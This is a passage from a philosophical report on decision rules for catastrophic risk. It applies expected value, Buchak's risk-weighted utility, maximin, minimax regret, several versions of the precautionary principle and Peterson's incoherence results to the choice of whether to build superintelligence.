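A rule that lowers the threshold for precaution as the stakes rise needs a limit. Otherwise, anyone could control our decisions by describing a large enough disaster. Häggström recognises this problem. A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone alive means 8,000 expected deaths. If we also count 10¹⁶ future people, which Bostrom once gave as a conservative estimate, the figure rises to ten billion. With his larger estimates, which include settling other galaxies, even a risk of one in 10³⁰ can mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks that ordinary acts such as crossing a street have a greater chance than one in 10³⁰ of setting off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took the calculation literally could hardly leave the house.

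Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid this. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. That seems an excellent trade. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and makes the probability 0.1% lower than before. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

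There are only three ways to respond, and none is attractive:

- A reckless theory recommends all the trades, and so gives up a sure benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- A timid theory allows the person to refuse one of the trades, even though the prize could be made as large as anyone liked and its probability would hardly fall.
- A theory can also deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

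Maximizing expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the same problem arises with bad outcomes. On a reckless theory, we should accept the certainty of many years of suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently many more. On a timid theory, we should sometimes refuse to make a terrible outcome vastly less bad if doing so would make it very slightly more likely. They find timidity especially implausible here, since another year of agony doesn't seem to matter less just because many came before it.

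A natural response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but this could make us ignore every outcome, because any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. The chance of living exactly ten more years, to the second, is tiny, and so is the chance of every other exact lifespan. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ignores the most extreme outcomes at each end of the distribution except to break ties. With a threshold of one in a million, for instance, we disregard the best and worst millionth of what might happen.

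Even that rule has trouble with repeated risks. A company could divide a dangerous project into 100,000 steps, each with a one-in-two-million risk of extinction, and ignore the risk at every step, even though the total risk would be about 5%. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to the whole project, or to all of humanity's choices together, and it isn't clear who would add up the risks.

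This objection is serious for arguments about the very worst futures, which might matter even at one chance in 10²² if there is no limit to how bad they could be. It is also serious for arguments that a minute chance of filling the universe with bliss justifies any risk. It has much less force against worries about extinction from AI, which we can take seriously without an unusual theory of tiny probabilities. A 5% risk, or even the superforecasters' 0.38%, is far larger than many risks that governments already regulate.

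### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Gamma represents caution by reducing the value of large gains. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that this misses part of risk aversion. Two people might agree about how good each outcome is, yet one might care more about what happens if things go badly. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, represents this attitude with a separate function. Beckstead and Thomas regard the theory as the best-defended alternative to ordinary expected utility.

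The risk-weighted value of a gamble starts with the value of its worst outcome, since the result will be at least that good. Each better outcome, taken in order from worst to best, adds its improvement over the previous one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If the weight equals that chance, *p*, the result is the ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might use *p*² instead, so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%.

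Suppose that a technology leads either to extinction, worth 0, or to a future worth 10, and that refusing it is worth 1. By ordinary expected value, building breaks even when 10*p* = 1, so the acceptable risk is 90%. With the squared weight it breaks even when 10*p*² = 1. The chance of success then has to be at least 32%, and the acceptable risk falls to 68%. The table also includes a more cautious person, who uses *p*³:

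| Value of the best future | Ordinary expected value | Weight *p*² | Weight *p*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 9% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% | 54% |
| 50 | 98% | 86% | 73% |

Squaring roughly halves the acceptable risk when it is small, but makes less difference when the best future is very good. In Jones's example of infinite consumption with gamma at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from about 7% to 3.6%. Someone who believed in a future 50 times as good as the present would still accept a very dangerous gamble.

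Risk weighting can matter more when there are futures worse than extinction. Take the society from the start of the report, which could carry on at a value of 100 or build a technology with a 1% chance of mass suffering (−1,000), a 9% chance of extinction (0), an 80% chance of modest gains (120) and a 10% chance of large ones (200). The expected value of building was 106. With the squared weight, it is:

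−1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.9² × 120 + 0.1² × 80 = 78

The society should now refuse, because the weight on mass suffering has risen from 1% to almost 2% and the weight on the large gains has fallen from 10% to 1%.

The same function gives a tiny chance of a very good outcome far less weight than an equal chance of a very bad one. A one-in-a-million chance of paradise counts as one in a trillion, but a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe counts as about two in a million. With this function, Buchak's theory therefore makes people much less interested in long shots without making them obsessed with remote disasters. It doesn't solve the devil's puzzle because, as Beckstead and Thomas note, if utility has no upper limit, a large enough prize can still make up for any reduction in its weight.

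The theory also doesn't specify which weight to use. A power of 1 gives ordinary expected value, while increasing the power of *p* without limit leads towards maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcome. When one person gambles with their own money, their attitude to risk can determine the weight, but a choice about superintelligence affects people with very different attitudes to risk, and the formula doesn't determine whose should count.

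### Whether risk aversion favours extinction

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that people who are more averse to risk may have less reason to prevent extinction, though the reverse seems natural. A future full of suffering could be worse than extinction, and it can happen only if humanity, or whatever replaces it, survives. A risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so they might see extinction as the safe option.

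Suppose that survival leads either to the best future, worth 1, or to the worst, worth −1, and that extinction is worth 0. By ordinary expected value, survival is better than extinction if the best future has more than a 50% chance. With the squared weight, that chance must be above about 71%. If the worst future is ten times as bad as the best is good, the required chance is about 91% by ordinary expected value and 95% with the squared weight.

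The effect is much stronger when both extremes are unlikely. Suppose the best future has a 1% chance, the worst has a 0.1% chance, and everything in between is worth about as much as extinction. The best future is ten times as likely as the worst, and ordinary expected value clearly favours survival. But squaring reduces the 1% to 0.01%, while the weight on the worst future nearly doubles to 0.2%, so a risk-averse person should prefer extinction. For that person to prefer survival, the best future would need a chance of about 4.5%, or 45 times that of the worst. MacAskill claims that people are much more likely to aim for good futures than bad ones, but that may not be enough to make survival the better choice for a risk-averse person.

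This example depends heavily on treating the futures in between as almost worthless. They are so likely that if they are worth even 0.2% as much as the best future, survival is better again. On a view with a low ceiling, an ordinary flourishing world is worth most of what is possible, far more than 0.2%. On the unbounded view, a common-sense utopia might be worth only 0.01% of the best future, which is too little. Pettigrew's conclusion is therefore a bigger problem for people who think a future spanning many galaxies would be vastly better than a good life for everyone on Earth than for people who would be content with the good life on Earth. The second group would have to worry about it if the worst future were also much worse than −1.

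People alive now are also either missing from the argument or outweighed by the future. On the existing-people view, extinction would take decades from each of eight billion people, nearly all of whom want to go on living. Even if an empty universe were safer, that wouldn't make it permissible to bring one about. Most moral views forbid killing people to prevent the possible suffering of others who do not yet exist. That is a good reason not to act on the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the ranking of outcomes is wrong.

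One could instead take the conclusion as evidence against the theory of risk. Beckstead and Thomas object to timid theories because they make our choices depend on distant events that we can't affect, and risk weighting has a similar problem. Suppose that a gamble offers a 25% chance of 10 and otherwise 0, and that refusing it is worth 1. With the squared weight, the gamble is worth 0.625, so we should refuse. Now suppose that a civilisation in a remote galaxy, which we can never influence, has an independent 50% chance of flourishing, which would be worth 1,000, and is otherwise worth 0. If we include it in the total, refusing is worth 251 and gambling is worth about 251.6, so we should gamble, although nothing about our own situation has changed. Someone who weighted risks this way would therefore have to consider the prospects of distant civilisations before deciding whether to build superintelligence.

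## When precaution tells us to avoid the worst case

Risk weighting gives bad outcomes extra influence, but it still needs a probability for each outcome. Many supporters of precaution want a rule that works when nobody can supply those probabilities. The philosopher Hans Jonas offered one in 1984, when he urged people to give more heed to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. Turner and Hartzell complain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) that he didn't say how much more.

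### What the main versions require

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

Principle 15 requires very little. Turner and Hartzell note that people who take no precautions still comply with it, as long as they don't use scientific uncertainty to justify themselves. For example, a government that declined to regulate AI because a rival country might pull ahead would not break the rule.

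The Rio Declaration is about the environment, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law and now covers threats to humanity's existence. They think this principle and the right to life together oblige states to regulate AI, even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is. Even if this reading of the law is right, a duty to reduce a risk doesn't settle how far to reduce it or what to give up to do so.

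In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a stronger version at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. Under their statement, reproduced in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), people should take precautions when an activity raises "threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. The harm need not be serious or irreversible. Whoever proposes the activity has the burden of proof. The decision process must be open and democratic, include the people who might be affected, and consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

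Under this version, an AI developer would have to show that a new system is safe, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous. A superintelligence might affect everyone alive, so the Wingspread statement comes close to Häggström's demand for broad consent. But the statement sets no standard of proof, and showing that a system has less than a 10% chance of killing everyone is very different from showing that the chance is below one in a million.

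The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a kind of harm, a level of evidence that an activity would cause it, and a remedy. Changing any of the three produces a new version.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible | Less than full certainty | Don't postpone cost-effective measures because of uncertainty |
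| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Causes not fully established | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on the proposer |
| Taleb and colleagues | Ruin that could spread through a whole system | Suspicion | Forbid the activity unless it is almost certainly safe |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Whatever precaution someone proposes |

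Manson rejects the catastrophe principle by comparing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case unbelievers go to hell. For all anyone knows, God might instead punish people who believe only to protect themselves. In the same way, any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe. Requiring more evidence of harm would avoid this problem, but Turner and Hartzell warn that if we require too much, the principle will no longer apply to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

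In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel lets the three parts vary from case to case, within limits. Uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat, and the remedy must be proportionate to how severe and how plausible the threat is. Steel makes proportionality more precise with two tests. A remedy is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it doesn't also rule it out. Among consistent remedies, efficiency favours the less costly ones. This is Steel's answer to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's charge that strong precaution forbids everything.

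Suppose we adopt the rule "ban anything that could possibly lead to an irreversible catastrophe". The rule would ban superintelligence. But enforcing a worldwide ban might need an authority strong enough to become a permanent tyranny, so the rule would also prohibit the ban, which therefore fails Steel's consistency test. Now suppose we require some scientific evidence of danger, and the remedy is to license the largest AI projects. If there is evidence that superintelligence could be lethal and none that licensing leads to catastrophe, licensing passes the test. Steel's tests don't show whether licensing would be enough, but they stop people from applying a stricter standard to the technology than to the precaution.

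### Maximin and its rivals

Maximin is a much more definite rule. One chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities.

Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a choice between an option worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another worth 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the favourable circumstances were 99% likely, the expected values would be about 7 and 14.9.

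The economist John Harsanyi gave a more vivid example in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). A New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or a fascinating, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker should take the dull job however unlikely a crash is, and nobody should ever cross a street. Harsanyi thought it irrational to base a choice entirely on a very unlikely disaster.

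When we have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, Harsanyi preferred to give them all the same probability and then choose the option with the best average outcome. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, objects that equal probabilities are as arbitrary as any others. With AI, the probability of extinction would depend on how we list the outcomes. It is 50% if the list is "success" and "extinction", but 25% if we split success into cures, wealth and better government.

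Another rule that needs no probabilities is minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what one gets and the most one could have got in the same circumstances, and the rule is to keep the largest possible regret as small as possible. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, the present 1 and the best future 50, and that AI will turn out to be either safe or lethal:

| Option | If AI is safe | If AI is lethal | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
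|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 49 |

Under maximin, society should refuse to build, because refusing is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. Under minimax regret, it should build, because missing the best future would be a loss of 49 and extinction a loss of only 1. If the best future were worth only 1.2, refusing would lose at most 0.2, and society should refuse under both rules. The recommendation under minimax regret changes when the best future is worth 2, while under maximin society should refuse however good the best future is.

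Both rules have defenders as readings of the precautionary principle. Some prefer minimax regret because it gives weight to lost benefits, while the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Steel points out that a principle meant to guide policy can't be identical to two conflicting rules.

### Gardiner's core principle

John Rawls, the political philosopher whom Harsanyi was criticising, agreed that maximin is not a good rule in general. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own position in it. He argued that maximin is reasonable for them because their situation has three unusual features. They can't assign probabilities to the outcomes. They care "very little, if anything" about gains above the minimum they can secure. And the options they reject could have results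 they would find hard to accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions, adding that the threats must be realistic. In his example, which Sunstein quotes, you choose between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it is sensible to take the second, since another $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

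Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions because scientists can't give reliable probabilities for the worst effects, those effects might be catastrophic, and the cost of cutting emissions is large but manageable. Sunstein doubts that people care as little about that cost as the conditions require, because much higher energy prices would probably increase poverty and unemployment.

Critics also object that Gardiner's principle is trivial. Steel observes that Gardiner's conditions make the choice easy, so rules that usually conflict with maximin lead to the same choice. The break-even formula supports this: if the best future is worth 1.001 and the present 1, the break-even risk is 0.1%, so even at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, refusal has the higher expected value. Gardiner's principle makes a difference only when the possible gain is large enough to tempt us and the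 risk is too unclear to compare with it. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single decision rule can capture precaution.

### Whether the probabilities are unknown

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where we can't. People can usually state a probability even under uncertainty. Sunstein cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who remarked that a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it.

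Tokson (2024), a law professor, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that estimates of extinction from AI are better than that. Tokson breaks the scenario into parts that have precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go, some systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. One can estimate a probability for each part and multiply the probabilities.

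The precedents make extinction a credible threat, but they are consistent with a wide range of probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds such a system, a 30% chance that it then has the wrong goals, and a 30% chance that this kills everyone. The probability of extinction is then about 7%. With 50%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.5%, and we can't tell from chess and extinct birds which set of numbers to use. Tokson also states that most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, but in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was that high only when the question mentioned loss of control.

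Tokson nevertheless recommends maximin for AI. This is awkward because maximin ignores the experts' estimates, and the case for using it is weaker the more reliable those estimates are.

Sunstein's idea of bounded uncertainty, in which we know that a probability lies within some range but not where, fits the evidence better. Suppose that the risk of extinction is somewhere between 0.4% and 20%, and that refusing AI is safe. If the best future is worth twice the present, the break-even risk is 50%, so by expected value society should build AI wherever the true risk lies in that range. If the best future is worth 1.2 times the present, the break-even risk is 17%, which is inside the range, and expected value gives no clear answer. The disagreement over estimates therefore matters to the decision only when the break-even risk falls within the range. Using maximin in both cases would ignore what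 the experts do know.

Futures worse than extinction come closer to pure uncertainty, since nobody has a good way to estimate their probability. But this also makes it harder to meet Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic, which the philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes all scholars of precaution seem to accept. The less we know about how an outcome could happen, the more reason we have to do without probabilities, but the less reason we have to consider that outcome at all. Extinction from AI is realistic by any reasonable standard. Large-scale suffering may be too, given how people treat farm animals, but it is much less clear that the very worst futures are.

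### Whether the gains matter little

Gardiner's principle requires that gains above the safe minimum matter little, so it depends on how good the best future would be. If value levels off soon above present life, this condition is at least nearly met. Jones's evidence on diminishing returns suggests that value does level off for people who are already rich, though a gain of a sixth from infinite consumption is still more than the "very little, if anything" that the condition allows. The condition might hold completely for a healthy 30-year-old who has enough money and thinks 70 years is a full life.

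The condition that people care little about gains above the safe minimum fails for someone who is dying and could be cured, because nearly everything they could hope for lies above that supposedly safe minimum. If a patient has one year to live without AI and would have 30 with it, their break-even risk is 1 − 1/30, or about 97%. The condition also fails for many people in extreme poverty, and for anyone who holds the unbounded view, on which even a common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best future. Sunstein says in general terms that removing the worst cases of AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

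A government can't settle the matter by asking whether the gains matter little to the average citizen, because an average doesn't show the conflict between the dying and the young.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Enormous gains from AI would then not count against maximin. Someone who thinks of extinction this way would refuse even a very good gamble. This view requires giving up continuity, the assumption that a small enough chance of any disaster is worth taking for some benefit. It is also demanding for the dying patient, who would have to value humanity's survival above any chance of their own. Some patients would, especially those with children, but a government shouldn't assume it.

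How much people would have to give up also depends on the precaution. Tokson supports basic safety requirements for developers, such as those in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Such requirements might delay a cure by a few months, whereas a permanent ban could prevent it. The claim that people care little about what they would give up is much more plausible for a delay of a few months than for the loss of the cure.

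Strictly applied, though, maximin does not support modest measures of this kind. If safety requirements cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, the worst outcome is still extinction, so someone who looks only at worst outcomes would see no improvement. Maximin favors a precaution only if it removes the worst outcome entirely, and such precautions are likely to cost the most.

### Whether refusing AI is safe

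In Steel's summary, one of Gardiner's conditions is that the precaution must be certain to prevent the catastrophe. Whether refusing to develop advanced AI meets this condition depends on who refuses.

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that Rawls's reasoning doesn't carry over to real policy. In Rawls's thought experiment, a single representative person makes a final choice between two well-defined options. Climate policy has no single decision-maker, and nobody knows in detail what a carbon-free energy system would look like or how to build it in time. A country's strict rules may also drive polluting industries abroad, and a government that goes too far may lose power to one that does nothing.

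If one country refuses to build superintelligence, another may build it, so the worst outcome for the country that refused is still extinction. Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, so it can't favor refusing over building. Refusing might still be wise, for example if it slowed the race or persuaded other countries to refuse too, because it would make extinction less likely, but maximin ignores how likely outcomes are.

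A worldwide agreement that everybody kept would remove the danger from AI but not the risks from other sources. If a war or an engineered virus could still kill everyone, the worst outcome is again equally bad with or without the agreement.

We can break the tie by considering futures worse than extinction. If astronomical suffering is possible only with advanced AI, the worst outcome of building it is worse than the worst outcome of refusing, and maximin favours refusal even though refusal isn't safe. But this argument depends on a highly speculative outcome, which may not pass Gardiner's test of realism.

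It also matters whether we compare outcomes for humanity or for individuals. Rawls's choosers think about the worst position a person might end up in. Without AI, some children will die painfully this year of diseases that AI might one day cure. If AI killed everyone, the worst-off people might again be children who died young. Judged only by the worst individual life, the two options look much alike, although eight billion people die in one. Most people would say that the number of deaths matters a great deal, but it makes no difference under a rule based only on the worst position.

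### Precaution that still counts the gains

Some versions of precaution give catastrophes special attention without ignoring everything else. Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a true catastrophe is. Politicians may put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. And sometimes nobody knows the probabilities.

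Only the last of these is a reason to depart from expected value, while the other two are reasons to calculate it properly and act on the result. A 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, though it may sound small. Anyone who counts those deaths should count the expected benefits just as carefully, including the lives that earlier cures would save.

In a later article, *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He makes exceptions where the worst cases are very bad and fairly probable, where they are improbable but bad enough to dominate the expected value, where nobody can assign probabilities, and where the distribution has a fat tail. In the first two situations, cost-benefit analysis already recommends removing the worst cases, so maximin adds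 nothing. Sunstein also advises caution about regulating a technology that offers a small chance of a miracle, which is a fair description of AI.

*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) proposes a way to choose the weights in risk-weighted expected utility when a decision affects many people. Under this proposal, if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume that they give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. This matters most for future people, whom we can't ask. If the most cautious reasonable weight is the *p*³ of the earlier example, society should accept up to a 6% risk of extinction for a future worth 1.2 and up to a 73% risk for one worth 50. Under maximin, it should accept no risk in either case. Buchak's approach needs probabilities, so it can't replace maximin where they are unknown. It also gives less guidance about people alive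 now, since a government could ask them how much risk they would accept.

The claim that the worst outcomes of AI are more extreme than the best has surprisingly little bearing on what maximin recommends. Maximin favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how good the best outcomes are or how far apart the worst ones are. If refusing to build AI is worth 1 and building it would bring either 0.9 or 50, maximin favours refusal, even though the possible gain is far larger than the possible loss. The difference in size matters only when we ask whether maximin is a sensible rule to use, because it can make the gains look small and the losses unacceptable.

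Even a huge asymmetry supports maximin only if we also lack usable probabilities, the threat is realistic, and refusing to build secures a life that people can accept. Suppose that the best future is worth 1.2, the worst −1,000 and refusal 1. If we knew that building had a one-in-a-million chance of bringing the worst future and would otherwise bring the best, it would gain 0.2 and lose only about 0.001 in expectation, and refusing would be as odd as turning down Harsanyi's job in Chicago. If refusing carried the same chance of the same disaster, we would gain nothing by it.

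## Where precautionary reasoning fails

Maximin doesn't favor either option when refusing AI could end as badly as building it. Stricter versions of the precautionary principle have a worse problem, because they can rule out both options.

### Rules that forbid every option

Suppose a town's well may carry cholera, and the chlorine that would kill the bacteria may slightly raise the risk of cancer. A rule against anything that might seriously harm health forbids adding the chlorine, but it also forbids leaving the well alone. The strongest forms of the principle are therefore incoherent, as Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* (2008). Sunstein explains in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people seldom notice the problem because they usually have only one of the dangers in mind. Someone who pictures a rogue superintelligence will think that precaution forbids building it, while someone who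 pictures an engineered pandemic that AI could have stopped may think that precaution forbids doing without AI.

A cautious society should compare the dangers instead of banning each of them. It should refuse AI if building it would raise the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 3%, but build it if doing so would lower that chance from 5% to 3%.

This saves the principle, but the repaired rule needs at least a judgement about which option is more dangerous. That judgement can depend on how long a period one considers, since background risk adds up.

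### Peterson's proof

A rule that looks only at the chance of catastrophe has another difficulty, which the philosopher Martin Peterson turned into a proof. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, shows that a weak form of precaution contradicts some ordinary-looking conditions on rational choice. His more general theorem uses four conditions:

1. **Precaution.** If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other. This applies only when the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
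2. **Archimedes.** If a good outcome becomes likelier at the expense of a better one, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
3. **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
4. **Total order.** It is possible to rank all the options, and anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.

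The conflict is easiest to see with two plans for developing AI:

| Plan | Extinction | Modest gains | End of most disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Fast | 3% | 7% | 90% |

If a 3% risk of extinction is sufficiently greater than a 1% risk, the precaution condition favours the slow plan, however much better the fast plan is in other ways. But the Archimedes condition implies that, in some cases, a better chance of ending disease can make up for a higher risk of extinction.

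Defenders of precaution drop the Archimedes condition. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, points out that precaution rests on the idea that some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to make up for them. The Archimedes condition rules this out, so the two conflict.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's statement of precaution compares only the most likely route to disaster under each option. For example, a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant might have to choose between two methods. The first would kill the team if a certain valve had failed, which has a 20% chance. The second would kill the team if any one of eight other parts had failed. Each of these parts has a 5% chance of having failed, and no more than one of them can have failed, so the total risk is 40%. Peterson's condition still favours the second method, because 5% is less than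 20%.

The conflict survives both objections. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, restates precaution so that it applies only to options with a single possible catastrophe and counts every way that catastrophe could happen. He also replaces the Archimedes condition with a much weaker one, which requires only that the riskier option be acceptable in at least one pair of options. These two conditions still contradict each other, even without dominance or total order. Anyone defending precaution must therefore make the strong claim that no such pair exists. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves similar results and concludes that precaution is hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

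Even if the precaution condition forbids only "sufficiently" large increases in risk, it can also force a society to reject smaller ones. Suppose that one extra percentage point of risk counts as sufficiently more, but half a point does not. A society might accept a rise from 1% to 1.5% for a cure for cancer, and then a rise from 1.5% to 2% for a cure for dementia. If its ranking is consistent, it must then prefer a 2% risk with both cures to a 1% risk with neither, which the condition forbids. To satisfy the condition, it must therefore reject at least one of the two smaller increases.

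A better response is to weigh benefits first and then avoid disaster. Stewart describes a rule that first keeps every option with the highest expected value on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then chooses from these the option whose lowest expected value across all such estimates is highest.

This example uses the earlier range of 0.4% to 20% for the risk of extinction. Extinction is worth 0, and refusal safely preserves the present, which is worth 1. If the best future is worth 1.2, building is worth between 0.96 and 1.195. Each option is best on some reasonable estimate, so both pass the first step. The second step favours refusal because its value of 1 is higher than building's lowest value of 0.96. If the best future is worth 2, building is worth at least 1.6, so refusal fails the first step and society should build. Under maximin, society should refuse in both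 cases.

This rule still depends on the highest reasonable estimate of the risk. If that estimate were 16% instead of 20%, society should build even for a future worth 1.2. Stewart also mentions a proposal by Bartha and DesRoches that reverses the order, so that society avoids catastrophe first and then considers expected value. People who think no benefit can justify a higher risk of extinction will prefer that order, but they have to accept that even the smallest difference in risk will determine the choice.

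Peterson's argument is also narrower than his title suggests. He allows that precaution may guide what we believe or how we decide, even if we cannot use it to choose between options. His argument does not apply to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay.

### A preference for the present

People may also call a choice cautious only because it keeps things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the other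 group's reliable service.

Wording can have a similar effect. In one experiment, a disease threatened 600 people, and 72% of participants preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described the same certain option as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. A person who takes the present as the reference point will see extinction from AI as a loss and a missed cure as a failure to gain something, and may give the cure too little weight.

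Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, should explain why the present amount is the best one. In their example, many people think that safely raising everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good, but hardly any of them would want to lower it, even though it would be a remarkable coincidence if our present level were exactly right.

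The test has several good answers. Evolution has probably given the human heart about the right size for the body. The United States might reasonably keep its old units because changing to metric would be expensive. And people might refuse a change they suspect would be an improvement because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

Bostrom and Ord respond to the appeal to uncertainty by noting that change can also bring unexpected benefits. If a tribe of our distant ancestors had debated whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, they could not have foreseen music or literature. Uncertainty is a reason to avoid change only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains.

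Bostrom and Ord add a second test for people who worry that the change itself would do harm. In their example, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent this, which suggests that people don't object to the higher level of intelligence itself.

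The reversal test is easier to pass for people who want a pause in AI development than for people who like the present pace. Someone who wants slower progress passes because they think a change in one direction would be an improvement. Someone who thinks it would be bad to go either faster or slower has to explain why competition between a few companies has produced the ideal speed. The test is weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, and superintelligence would be a very large change. It also does not distinguish reversible steps from irreversible ones.

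### Evidence that comes only from building

Peterson's *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007) opens with a clinical trial in London in March 2006, in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill soon after receiving a new anti-inflammatory drug. It was an early trial, the stage when a drug that has passed laboratory and animal tests is first given to people. A rule that nobody may take a drug until it has been proved safe for humans would have protected the volunteers, but it would also have prevented every other new drug, because a drug can't be proved safe for humans until some humans have taken it.

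Requiring developers to prove an AI system safe before building it can be circular. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. If he is right, a ban on building the system would also prevent researchers from getting the best evidence about its safety.

One can break the circle by asking for more evidence as more people are exposed to the danger. Six people take a drug before 6,000 do, and a developer can study a model in isolation before connecting it to anything. The Wingspread statement allows this because it sets no standard of proof.

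Small trials work less well when one failure could kill everyone. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Nobody could collect such a record for superintelligence, since the first failure might end the trials. The evidence would have to come from theory or from weaker systems, which may behave differently. If the only way to find out whether a system will kill everyone is to run it, the lack of proof is a better reason not to run it than to drop the demand for proof.

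### Leaving the lead to someone less careful

A developer that drops out as a precaution can raise the total risk if a rival carries on. Suppose a careful company's superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and a careless company's would have a 30% chance. Whoever finishes first prevents the other from launching, and the careful company has a 60% chance of finishing first. If both continue, the risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%, or 18%. If the careful company drops out, the risk rises to 30%.

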